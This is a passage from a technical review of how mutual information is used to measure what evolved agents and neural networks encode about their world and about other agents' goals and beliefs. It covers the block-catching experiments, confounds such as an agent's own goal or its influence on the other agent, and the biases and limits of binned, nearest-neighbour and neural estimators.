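Marstaller and colleagues tested R on agents on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block falls towards the agent for 20 time steps, moving one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-square blind spot in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from at least two time steps.

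Each controller had four sensor nodes, two output nodes and ten internal nodes. Some controllers were artificial neural networks whose connections could evolve, with internal values between −1 and 1. Others were Markov networks, in which logic gates connect nodes that are either on or off. The researchers evolved each kind in 200 runs of 10,000 generations, with 100 agents in each population, and tested each agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction.

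The world can be in 1,600 states, which the researchers reduced to four yes-or-no properties:

- whether any sensor is active
- whether the block is to the agent's left or right
- whether the block is small or large
- whether it is moving left or right

They computed R for each property, and also for each property in each node, as $I(E_i;M_j|S)$. This gives the kind of table described in the last section, but accounts for the current sensor readings. In the network they examined closely, some nodes mainly held information about one property and others about several. Information about a property was usually spread over several nodes, and they conclude that nodes often represent properties jointly.

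Both R and performance rose over the generations, but this is weak evidence of a link because any two quantities that increase over time will look related. A better test is whether the runs that ended with higher R also ended with better performance. In the Markov networks they tended to, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across the 200 runs. In the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. Eighteen Markov runs reached a perfect score and no neural run did, though the best neural networks made only three mistakes in 80 trials.

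The Markov networks also came to rely less on their current input. As these networks evolved, the mutual information between their sensor readings and their next action rose and then fell, while the part of the action that current readings could not predict grew. The neural networks' actions stayed predictable from their sensor readings.

Schossau and colleagues later selected for R directly. In the same task, they multiplied each agent's fitness by a factor that increased with R, and repeated the evolution 128 times. Populations adapted faster and reached higher average performance than with selection on performance alone. This is better evidence than a correlation that R is useful, because the experimenters manipulated the selection for it. However, they point out that R need not track fitness. An agent may represent an approaching threat but fail to respond, or do well by reacting to its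 sensors alone.

### Why the score peaked two steps back

Marstaller and colleagues also compared current internal states with earlier states of the world, still conditioning on the current sensors. In both kinds of network, R increased with each step back in time up to two steps, then fell at three. They suggest that the peak reflects the two time steps an agent needs to judge which way the block is moving.

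Their four properties complicate that reading. A block's size and direction never change during a trial, so a network that remembers them gets the same score at every lag. The peak must come from the two properties that do change, which are the side the block is on and whether any sensor is active. The current sensor readings determine whether a sensor is active now, so this property adds nothing to R in the present. It can add to R at earlier steps, because the current readings don't determine the earlier ones. Part of the rise may therefore be an artefact of the definition. The rest would fit networks that remember where the block was a moment ago, which an agent needs to work out the direction.

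If another agent's goal stays fixed throughout an episode, the curve of mutual information over time lags will be flat, except where episodes begin and end. A peak can show when the network took in the information only if the target variable changes during the episode.

### Reducing a neural unit to one bit

To calculate R in the neural networks, Marstaller and colleagues converted each internal value to a single bit, 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. They state that this introduces no bias. They argue that dividing a continuous variable into $2^n$ narrow bins per unit of range gives it an entropy of about $h + n$ bits, where $h$ is its differential entropy (the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables), and that the $n$ terms cancel in the mutual information.

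The argument is correct for very narrow bins, as they say themselves. But two bins across the whole range from −1 to 1 are not narrow. The data processing inequality also holds when one conditions on the sensors, so for any function $f$ of the internal states

$$I(E;f(M)|S) \le I(E;M|S)$$

Thresholding can leave R unchanged or lower it, but never raise it.

Thresholding can remove much of the information a unit carries. The hunting-or-resting unit from the first section is 0 for resting and +1 or −1 for hunting. Thresholding turns both 0 and +1 into 1, which lowers the score from 1 bit to 0.31 bits. A unit that is 0.2 for one goal and 0.8 for the other would drop from 1 bit to zero, because both values become 1.

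This loss affects only the neural networks, because the nodes of a Markov network are already binary. Discretisation could therefore have caused some of the gap in R between the two kinds of network, and it could also have hidden a correlation between R and fitness in the neural networks. Marstaller and colleagues argue that it can't have caused the gap, so they attribute the Markov networks' higher R to their higher fitness. The published scores don't show how large the effect was. Rescoring the neural networks with more bins would help, but it would need more data.

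### What the nodes represent

Hintze and colleagues repeated the block task in a 16 × 32 world with three kinds of network: Markov networks, simple recurrent networks, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have extra components for retaining information. They evolved 400 populations of each kind and analysed those that reached perfect performance, which were 154 Markov, 130 simple recurrent and 64 LSTM populations. They dropped the active-sensor property and computed R for size, location and direction in each of ten hidden nodes.

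Hintze and colleagues measured how much a node mixes, or "smears", different properties. For each pair of properties, they took the smaller of the node's two information scores, then added up the results. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size has an overlap of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. By this measure, Markov networks mixed properties least and simple recurrent networks most. Markov networks also resisted sensor noise best and simple recurrent networks worst, and Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make networks fragile. They compared only three kinds of network, which is limited evidence for that conclusion. The overlap also doubles if every score doubles, so a network can look more smeared just because it holds more information.

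Markov networks separate concepts more cleanly than some other networks, but not completely. *Markov Brains* (2017) reports that groups of their nodes tend to represent compound concepts rather than simple ones. If they represent other agents in the same way, a network may encode "a skilled opponent coming from the left" without encoding skill or goal separately. Each of the researcher's rows would then pick up part of that compound concept.

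### Evolved agents with others around them

The block task has no second agent, but an earlier study that also used mutual information did include other agents. Yerushalmi and Teicher (2008), in *Inevitable Evolutionary Temporal Elements in Neural Processing*, evolved simulated organisms that had spiking neurons and needed to find mates. In one test they held an organism at the centre of two scenes in turn, each with four motionless agents, two of each sex. They calculated how much information pairs of neurons carried about which scene the organism was in. In another test the organism moved freely, and the target variable was whether more potential mates were on its right or its left.

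In the second test, the scores rose over the generations for both firing rates and the relative timing of spikes, though the timing scores were very small. In the first test, only the timing scores rose. Yerushalmi and Teicher studied spike timing and drew conclusions about it, but their study is less helpful for locating information about other agents. Its target variables were the scene and the positions of mates, and the motionless agents had no changing goals or beliefs to encode. The organisms could also smell a distinctive odour from potential mates, and the scores did not condition on the sensors, so a neuron that only relayed the smell would have scored well.

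Later work evolved agents in interacting pairs but measured general properties of their neural activity. *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (Candadai, Setzler and colleagues, 2019) measured its complexity, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* estimated how many dimensions it occupied with and without a partner. Neural activity can become more complex or occupy more dimensions when a partner is present without encoding anything specific about that partner. The work by Sangati and Hofmann described earlier comes closer to measuring information about the other agent, because its target was the partner's motor output.

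### The observing agent's own goal

An agent's own goal can be informative about another agent's goal. Suppose an observing agent and another agent each pursue a different one of three targets, and all six combinations are equally likely. The other agent's goal has an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Knowing the observing agent's goal leaves two possibilities, which reduces the entropy to 1 bit. Hidden units that store only the observing agent's own goal therefore have 0.58 bits of mutual information with the other agent's goal, even if the observing agent has never looked at the other agent.

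Conditioning on the agent's own goal brings that score to zero. Units that store the other agent's goal would score 1.58 bits before conditioning and 1 bit after. In a fully cooperative game, where both agents always have the same goal, conditioning brings every score to zero, so the two kinds of unit are indistinguishable. To tell them apart, the researcher needs episodes in which the two goals vary at least partly independently.

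Language models appear to mix up another agent's priorities with their own. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, each model with a private table of how many points every issue was worth. A model then read each of the 160 fixed transcripts and named a negotiator's top priority, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. This reader also had its own points table. It was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when the two tables were opposed, even though the transcripts were identical.

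A baseline reader scored 53.8%, so most of the gap arose because matching tables inflated the reader's score. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for aligned and opposed preferences. They tested answers, not activations, but the same precaution applies to probes. If the training episodes mostly pair agents with similar goals, a probe for the partner's goal may learn to read the observing agent's goal instead.

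### Beliefs and the state of the world

Another agent's belief is harder to separate from the actual state of the world, because accurate beliefs match the world. Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and the other agent's belief about its location is correct on 75% of trials, whichever box the food is in. The next table compares three possible hidden units in an observing agent that always knows where the food is.

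| What the unit records | Score for the belief (bits) | Score given the world (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the food is | 0.19 | 0 |
| Where the other agent thinks it is | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Whether the other agent is mistaken | 0 | 0.81 |

The first unit scores $1 - h(0.25) = 0.19$ bits because the belief is usually true, but it adds nothing once the world is known. The second unit's conditional score is $h(0.25) = 0.81$ bits, which is all the uncertainty about the belief that remains when one knows where the food is. The third unit shows why both columns are useful. Its ordinary score is zero, because knowing that someone is mistaken doesn't reveal what they believe until one also knows the truth, but its conditional score equals that of the belief unit.

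If every belief in the recording were true, the first two units would have identical activations, so no calculation could separate them. Both would score 1 bit for the belief and 0 bits after conditioning on the world. The conditional score can't exceed the binary entropy $h(f)$, where $f$ is the share of false beliefs, so its maximum is 0.47 bits when 10% of beliefs are false and 1 bit when 50% are. An agent that is always wrong doesn't help either, because the world still determines its belief.

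Psychologists arrived at the same design through research on theory of mind. In a standard false-belief task, someone sees an object in one place and leaves, the object is moved, and the participant has to say where that person thinks it is. According to Bloom and German (2000), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others set out the logic in 1978 in response to a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They argued that correctly predicting another individual's actions is not enough to show this, since one can often do that just by knowing the facts of the situation.

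In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) applied the design to individual neurons. They recorded 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, while 11 people listened to short stories and answered questions about them. Forty-nine of the neurons distinguished a character's false beliefs from true ones, and their combined activity did so with 78% accuracy. If true and false beliefs are equally frequent, that accuracy implies at least 0.24 bits of mutual information between the neurons' activity and whether the belief was true or false.

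The researchers then tested several rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons signal any mismatch between past and present | Apply the decoder to outdated physical records, such as a photograph of where a jar used to be | 50% (chance) |
| The neurons signal that the object has moved | Compare false beliefs with cases where the character watches the move through a window | 77% |
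| The neurons signal any false belief, including one's own | Apply the decoder to the participants' own imagined false beliefs | 49% (chance) |

The last test used another 112 neurons from four people. Like conditioning, each test separates the belief from a variable that usually goes with it, but through the design of the experiment rather than by calculation. The results are good evidence that these neurons did not just respond to a changed scene. Still, neurons that distinguish true from false beliefs are more like the third unit in the food example than the second. When Jamali and colleagues tried to decode what the belief was about, using six categories such as foods or containers, accuracy was lower, at 64% (chance was 50%).

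Another agent's false belief can still match the observing agent's own belief. If both agents saw the food go into the left box and neither saw someone move it, a unit that encodes the observing agent's own outdated view will also match the other agent's false belief. Conditioning on the food's true location doesn't remove the unit's mutual information with that belief. The rival variable here is the observing agent's own view, so the recording must include trials on which the two agents' views differ. *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* (Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues, 2021) created such differences by giving human volunteers some information that others lacked.

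False beliefs may not be the only way to separate another agent's state of mind from the state of the world. Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, argue that researchers have confused the ability to represent false beliefs with the more general ability to represent how someone else understands the world when it differs from one's own understanding. For example, the other agent may not know where the food is. The world doesn't determine whether it knows, so a unit that tracks its knowledge can still share information with it after conditioning on the world. Bloom and German propose dropping the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind, partly because passing it takes other abilities. That objection mostly concerns children who fail the task. When researchers read a network, they need the trials to separate the other agent's belief from the state of the world, whether or not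 the network answers any question correctly.

Tracking a false belief is also weaker evidence if both agents are working from the same material. Li and colleagues asked their negotiating agents what the partner believed about them. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The researchers explain the match by saying that both answers come from the shared conversation. A single model also answered the questions for both sides, so some of the agreement may come from it making the same mistake in both roles.

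### When the observing agent causes the state it seems to predict

Mutual information is symmetric, so a high score is equally compatible with the observing agent influencing the other agent. Suppose the observing agent picks one of two doors at random and the other agent then follows it on 90% of trials. A hidden unit that holds the observing agent's plan will have 0.53 bits of mutual information with the other agent's goal, before the other agent has formed that goal. This looks like an accurate prediction even if the observing agent has no information about the other agent beyond its own plan.

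*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses mutual information between agents' hidden states to find groups of agents. It stresses that the measure is observational and not directly causal, so the links in its graphs have no direction.

The block-catching task has a mild form of this problem. Marstaller and colleagues counted the output nodes among the internal states, and one of the properties they scored is which side of the agent the block is on. An agent that keeps moving right tends to leave the block on its left, so an output node can have information about the block's relative position because the agent's movement helped produce that position. The scores for size and direction avoid this problem because the agent can't change the block's size or direction.

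A network can have similar mutual information with its environment whether it drives the environment or is driven by it. In *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) evolved 100 three-neuron networks that received no input and drove their environment with a rhythm they generated themselves. They then fed the recorded rhythms to 100 random networks that could not affect anything. Both groups had similar amounts of mutual information with the environment's next state.

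In a second experiment, networks received a stimulus and, after a delay, had to classify a second one as larger or smaller. The second was always one unit above or below the first, so any network with information about the first also had information about the second. Random networks that could not do the task held as much of this information overall as networks evolved to do it. Candadai and Izquierdo found a difference only when they tracked the information over time, because the random networks lost it during the delay. Similarly, an observing agent's network could have high mutual information with an opponent's next move merely because that move depends on something the agent has seen.

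To find the source of the information, one study used partial information decomposition to separate what came from the network's own past from what came from the environment's past. This correctly identified the driver in the first experiment, but only in a short window before the network and environment became synchronised. After that, both held the same information, so the method could no longer identify the source. The study also limited the method to cases where influence runs one way, which excludes two agents that respond to each other.

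Conditioning on the observing agent's own plan removes the score in the two-door example, but it can also remove the score of a unit that does encode the other agent's goal. If the observing agent correctly predicts that goal and chooses its own door accordingly, its plan contains the prediction, and conditioning on the plan may bring the unit's score to zero. Timing doesn't resolve the question either, because a prediction and a cause both come before the event.

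Changing the interaction is more reliable. The researcher can replace the other agent with a recording of its behaviour from an earlier episode, as Sangati and Hofmann did for a different purpose. A recording can't follow the observing agent, so any remaining score must have another source. In the two-door example, the score would fall to zero. The researcher can also block the observing agent's view of the other agent. If the score stays the same, it doesn't come from watching the other agent during that episode, although a shared clock or prior knowledge could still explain it. One drawback of using a recording is that the network may never have encountered a partner that doesn't react, and its hidden units may then behave differently than they would with a live partner.

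## How accurately can mutual information be estimated from activations?

The worked examples so far used known probabilities, but a researcher who records a network's activations has only a finite set of samples, each pairing an activation with the other agent's goal, belief or skill. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many values the two variables can take and how high the true mutual information is. A few hundred samples can be enough for one unit and a two-valued goal, but even 100,000 may be too few for a whole layer and a target with many dimensions.

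### Counting samples in bins

The simplest estimator sorts the activations into bins and counts. If $n(t,u)$ of the $N$ samples have target value $t$ and an activation in bin $u$, the plug-in formula uses shares of the sample in place of the true probabilities:

$$\hat I = \sum_{t,u} \frac{n(t,u)}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n(t,u)}{n(t)\,n(u)}$$

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) notes that the binned estimate converges to the true mutual information if the number of samples grows first and the bins then shrink, as long as the variables have proper densities. With a fixed number of samples, shrinking the bins eventually makes the estimate worse.

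The estimate is usually too high when the variables are unrelated, because random unevenness in the counts looks like a relationship. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, give the standard approximation for entropy. With $K$ possible outcomes, the plug-in entropy falls short of the true one by about $(K-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, because a small sample makes a distribution look less spread out than it is. Mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The joint entropy has the most outcomes and therefore the largest shortfall, so the difference comes out too high. For $K_T$ target values and $K_U$ bins, all combinations being possible, the bias is

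$$\frac{(K_TK_U-1)-(K_T-1)-(K_U-1)}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{(K_T-1)(K_U-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

For two independent variables with 8 bins each and 150 samples, the formula gives a bias of 49/(2 × 150) = 0.163 nats, or 0.24 bits (nats are used with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits). That is almost as much as the 0.28 bits for the unit that matched the goal on 80% of trials. If the target is a two-valued goal instead, the bias drops to 7/300 nats, or 0.03 bits.

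Repeating the recording won't reveal bias in the estimate, because several recordings can give similar scores that are all wrong. The documentation of *minet*, a software package that infers gene networks from mutual information, gives an upper limit on the variance of the plug-in entropy that depends only on the number of samples, while the bias also grows with the number of bins.

### The Miller-Madow correction and empty bins

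The Miller-Madow correction adds the expected shortfall back to each entropy estimate. For independent variables, this means subtracting the bias above from the score. Gehlen and colleagues point out that the correction is valid only if the sample contains each outcome many times. The example doesn't meet that condition because it has 64 combinations of bins and only 2.3 samples per combination. Even if all combinations are equally likely, about six stay empty on average, and the exact average score is about 0.27 bits, slightly more than the formula gives.

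Empty bins also affect the choice of $K$. In *minet*, $K$ is the number of bins with non-zero probability. A researcher usually doesn't know that number and counts the occupied bins instead, as *Measurement Entropy and Conditional Information in Time-Reversed Young Interferometry*, a 2026 optics paper, recommends. The choice matters most when the two variables are strongly related. The next table compares the independent variables with a unit that copies an eight-valued target perfectly, again with 150 samples and equally likely values.

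| | Independent variables | Unit copies the target |
|---|---|---|
| True score (bits) | 0 | 3 |
| Average plug-in score | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Occupied combinations | about 58 | 8 |
| Corrected, counting all 64 combinations | 0.04 | 2.73 |
| Corrected, counting occupied combinations | 0.07 | 3.00 |

In the first column, the empty combinations could have occurred but didn't, so leaving them out makes the correction too small. In the second column, they are impossible, so counting them subtracts a quarter of a bit to correct a bias that doesn't exist. Counting only occupied combinations is the safer rule here, though it leaves unrelated units with a small positive score.

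Another way to remove the bias is to measure how it changes with the sample size $N$. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* computes the score on smaller subsets of the data, plots it against $1/N$ and extends the line to $1/N = 0$, which corresponds to unlimited data. This method works without a count of possible outcomes, but it needs enough samples for the plot to be straight.

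### Choosing the bins

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of samples. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* favors equal numbers for roughly bell-shaped data, because equal widths leave very few samples in the outermost bins. Hidden units in modern networks commonly output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, which can make equal numbers impossible. If a unit outputs zero on 70% of trials, all of those trials have to share a bin.

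The size of the bins matters more than their type. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested bins holding equal numbers of points on simulated data with known mutual information. Small bins gave overestimates and large bins gave underestimates. If every activation has its own bin, the estimate equals the entropy of the target, whatever the unit encodes, and if all activations share one bin, the estimate is zero. Some size in between gives the right answer, but Ross found no way to identify it from simple properties of the data. For two data sets of 10,000 points that differed only in the shape of their distributions, the best bins held about 100 and about 600 points.

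### Nearest-neighbour estimation

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid fixed bins by letting the data set the resolution. The method of Kraskov and colleagues, usually called KSG, treats each sample as a point whose two coordinates are the values of the two variables. For each point it does the following:

1. Find the distance to the $k$-th nearest other point, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in the two coordinates.
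2. Count the points that lie within that distance in the first coordinate alone ($n_x$), and do the same for the second ($n_y$).
3. Combine the counts and average over all points:

$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the average, the result is in nats, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Each point therefore contributes roughly the logarithm of $kN/(n_xn_y)$. With 1,000 points and $k = 3$, if about 55 points are close in each coordinate, about 3 would be close in both by chance, so the ratio is about 1 and the contribution is near zero. If only 10 are close in each coordinate, the ratio is 30, which indicates strong dependence.

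KSG was designed for two continuous variables, whereas another agent's goal is usually discrete. Ross adapted the method to this case. For each sample, one finds the $k$-th nearest activation among the samples with the same target value, then counts how many samples of any kind, $m$, lie within that distance. If $N_t$ is the number of samples with that target value, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \langle\psi(N_t)+\psi(m)\rangle$$

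Suppose half the samples have the goal "left" and $k$ is 3. If the unit doesn't encode the goal, a "left" sample has about three "right" neighbours within the distance to its third "left" neighbour, so $m$ is around 6 and the score is close to zero. If "left" and "right" activations never mix, $m$ is always 3 and the score is 1 bit. Ross found that $k = 3$ works well and that the method is more accurate than binning unless one happens to guess a good bin size.

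Both versions assume that the density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. In every test that Kraskov and colleagues ran on independent variables, KSG's average estimate was zero, apart from random fluctuations. This is useful when searching a network in which most units are irrelevant, though they couldn't prove that it always holds. Individual estimates still vary, so a separate test is needed to check whether a particular score could have arisen by chance.

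Repeated values violate the assumptions of nearest-neighbour estimation, so units that are often exactly zero are a problem here too. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the method to data that mix discrete and continuous values, and to conditional scores like those used in the previous section.

Strong dependence is a bigger problem. When two variables are almost functions of each other, the points lie along a thin curve, so the density varies greatly within a neighbourhood. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proved that the number of samples KSG needs grows exponentially with the true score. A variant of KSG for two one-dimensional variables can't return more than $\ln(N-1)+(k-1)/k$ nats, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples and $k=1$. Gao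 and colleagues remark that this hardly matters for telling independent variables from dependent ones. It matters little for a two-valued goal too, since the true score can't exceed 1 bit. Gao and colleagues also proposed a correction that fits a small rotated box to the points in each neighbourhood.

High dimensions are a separate difficulty because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give a rough rule in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If the smallest detail of the distribution is a tenth of its range, estimation needs far more than $10^d$ samples, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions. This means far more than 100 samples for a pair of single values, and far more than 10 billion for ten dimensions. They report that traditional estimators often fail above about ten dimensions.

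### Neural lower bounds

To score a whole layer, researchers often train a second network, called the critic, to tell matching pairs of values from shuffled ones. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best-known version, MINE. It relies on an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any function $f$ with finite averages:

$$I(T;U) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f(T,U)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(T,U)}\big]$$

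Each matched pair combines a target value and an activation from the same moment of an episode, while each shuffled pair combines them from different moments. Training adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side, and the largest value becomes the estimate. The two sides are equal when $f$ is the logarithm of how many times more often a pair occurs matched than shuffled, plus any constant.

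MINE assumes that the critic is flexible enough to approximate that function and that training finds it. If either assumption fails, the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, because the inequality holds for true averages and MINE uses averages over samples. A flexible critic can memorise which pairs belong together, and its score on the training data then rises above the true mutual information.

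The second term is hard to estimate because it averages an exponential, which a few rare pairs with a high $f$ can dominate. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show how this limits the estimate. An event with probability $1/N$ is missing from $N$ samples at least a quarter of the time. If $f$ reaches its maximum $F$ in that event, the true average of the exponential is at least $e^F/N$, however small the sample average is. A cautious estimate has to account for this possibility, so it can't exceed $F - \ln(e^F/N) = \ln N$.

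Belghazi and colleagues claimed to prove that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the limit on the critic's output.

InfoNCE, a related method, has lower variance but a fixed ceiling. It takes a batch of $B$ matched pairs and has the critic work out which of the $B$ target values goes with each activation:

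$$\hat I_{\text{NCE}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ln\frac{e^{f(t_i,u_i)}}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{f(t_j,u_i)}}$$

The numerator is one of the $B$ positive terms summed in the denominator, so the fraction can't exceed $B$ and the estimate can't exceed $\ln B$ nats. With a batch of 256, the limit is $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits, even if the true value is 50 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues used batches of 128 and saw the estimates level off near 7 bits. The limit doesn't matter for a two-valued goal, because half the batch has the same goal as any given sample. Even the best critic can only narrow 256 candidates to 128, which is 1 bit.

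### What no estimator can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit that applies to every method. Consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. For $N \ge 50$, and on any data at all, that procedure returns at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with at least 96% probability.

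The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose 1,000 samples of a variable all have different values. The variable might have infinitely many possible values, or only a few tens of millions, in which case 1,000 samples would still rarely include a repeat. We can't tell these cases apart from the samples, so a lower bound on the entropy that must hold in both can't exceed the entropy in the second case. With $N$ samples, that entropy is about the logarithm of $N^2$ plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information.

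For 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, which is well above the three bits needed for a mental state like the one in Arnold and colleagues' experiments. Guaranteeing a score of 100 bits would require about 90 trillion samples.

The theorem limits only what can be guaranteed, so an estimator may still return a correct high value without certifying it. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that estimates two entropies separately and takes their difference. The limit also applies only to procedures that make no assumptions about the distribution, and knowing that the other agent has two possible goals rules out the distributions that make the problem hard.

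### Targets with few values and targets with many dimensions

A goal, a yes-or-no belief or a coarse skill level has little entropy, so the true score is low. A low score isn't necessarily hard to detect. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, determined how many samples one needs to tell a score of zero from a score of at least $\varepsilon$, for discrete variables with $d_A$ and $d_C$ values, where $d_A$ is the larger number. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer is the smaller of

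$$\frac{d_A^{3/4}d_C^{1/4}}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d_A^{2/3}d_C^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the first expression is smaller, so detecting a score half as large takes twice as many samples. Replacing a two-valued goal and an eight-bin activation with two variables of 1,024 values each multiplies the number of samples needed by about 180.

Mutual information is much harder to estimate between all the activations in a layer and a target such as an opponent's entire plan. Accuracy then depends on whether the relationship between the two is simple. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits through a nonlinear transformation. When the shared part had ten dimensions, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. When it had 100, their estimators recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000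 samples. When it had 500, each dimension carried about 0.008 bits, and the estimators could not give a reliable estimate.

Their procedure includes checks that most neural estimators lack. It stops training when the score on held-out data peaks, then reports the training score from that point. It makes the critic larger until the estimate stops rising. Finally, it repeats the calculation on smaller parts of the data, as in the odour-plume study, and extrapolates to unlimited data. If the results don't lie on a straight line, the procedure reports failure. On pairs of noisy images that shared only the identity of a digit, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3. The checks can still miss errors, because a critic that is too simple for the data can produce a straight line and a wrong estimate.

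*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of estimators, none of which was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. In tests on photographs, the form of the data mattered a lot. The tests paired images of the same class and used a trained network to reduce each image to 16 numbers. KSG, a nearest-neighbour method, was then never off by more than 0.01 nats. Another nearest-neighbour method had an error equal to the true value each time, as it would if it always returned zero. With 512 numbers per image, KSG didn't finish in the time allowed, but MINE and InfoNCE stayed within about 0.05 nats of the true value.

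Neural estimators did worse on raw images. On unprocessed pictures of digits, MINE was off by 0.24 to 0.40 nats when the true value was between 0.5 and 2.3. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data first, even for neural methods. This is encouraging for research on hidden layers, which often already hold a compressed version of the input. By the data processing inequality, though, compression can discard the information the researcher is looking for.

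They also tested MINDE, which estimates mutual information with diffusion models. It was the most accurate method when mutual information was high, but it needed the most data. On 64-dimensional variables that shared 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats when the variables had a bell-shaped distribution, but only 50 after a one-to-one rescaling made the distribution flat. Such a rescaling doesn't change the true mutual information, so two layers with equal information about another agent could get different estimates just because their activations have different distributions.

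### Deterministic networks

Most trained networks are deterministic when they run, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the input and the activations are continuous, their mutual information is usually infinite, because an exact real-valued activation can identify the input to unlimited precision. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) mentions the simplest case, in which the two variables are identical.

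Noise makes the score finite, but the amount of noise then determines the score. Gao and colleagues consider a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a copy of it with a little random noise. As the width $\eta$ of the noise shrinks, the mutual information grows like $\log(1/\eta)$. It is about 3.4 bits for noise of width 0.1 and 6.6 bits for 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction adds 3.3 bits. The number of bins affects the score in the same way. Foresti and colleagues point out that when an evenly spread variable is sorted into $n$ equal bins, the mutual information between the binned version and the original is exactly $\log n$. For the same variable, 8 bins give 3 bits of mutual information and 1,024 bins give 10.

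With a finite set of inputs, mutual information is finite but may not be informative about the network. If a recording contains 1,024 different, equally frequent inputs and each one produces different activations, the mutual information between inputs and activations is 10 bits. An untrained network with random weights would usually give the same value.

This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that hidden layers go through two phases in training, first gaining information about the correct answer and then slowly losing information about the input. They argued that the second phase, compression, helps networks generalise to new data. They estimated mutual information by sorting activations between −1 and 1 into 30 equal bins.

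Saxe and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that the compression came largely from using units that squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. While the weights are small, a unit's activations can spread over all 30 bins, which allows a score of up to 4.9 bits. As the weights grow, most activations fall in the two end bins, and the score drops towards 1 bit. In exact arithmetic, squashing loses no information because it is reversible. Networks without squashing units generally showed no such compression, and some still generalised well.

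Goldfeld and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the true mutual information in such deterministic networks is either infinite or constant, so the changes in the earlier plots had to come from the binning. They added a small amount of noise to the units, which made the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Compression then occurred in some networks, when the activations for inputs of the same class clustered together. They argued that the binned scores had been tracking this clustering.

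Using 30 bins with equal numbers of samples wouldn't have settled the dispute. Squashing the activations preserves their order, so it wouldn't change which bin each sample falls in. But for any deterministic unit that never repeats a value, the estimated mutual information with its input would be exactly $\log_2 30$ bits throughout training.

Another agent's goal is a better target than the whole input, because a two-valued goal limits the mutual information to 1 bit. The precision of the activations can still affect where the estimate falls between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden unit records the light level to two decimal places, and its activation is one millionth higher when the other agent's goal is left. Light level and goal are independent. The exact mutual information between the unit and the goal is 1 bit, but the estimate is zero with bins of width 0.01 centred on the light levels, and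 practically zero with added noise of that width. A later unit would need a weight of around a million and a way to cancel the light level to respond strongly to the goal, so the lower figure is more sensible here. In general, the bin width or noise level should reflect the smallest difference the rest of the network can use.

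## How can a real link be told from chance, drift and shared inputs?

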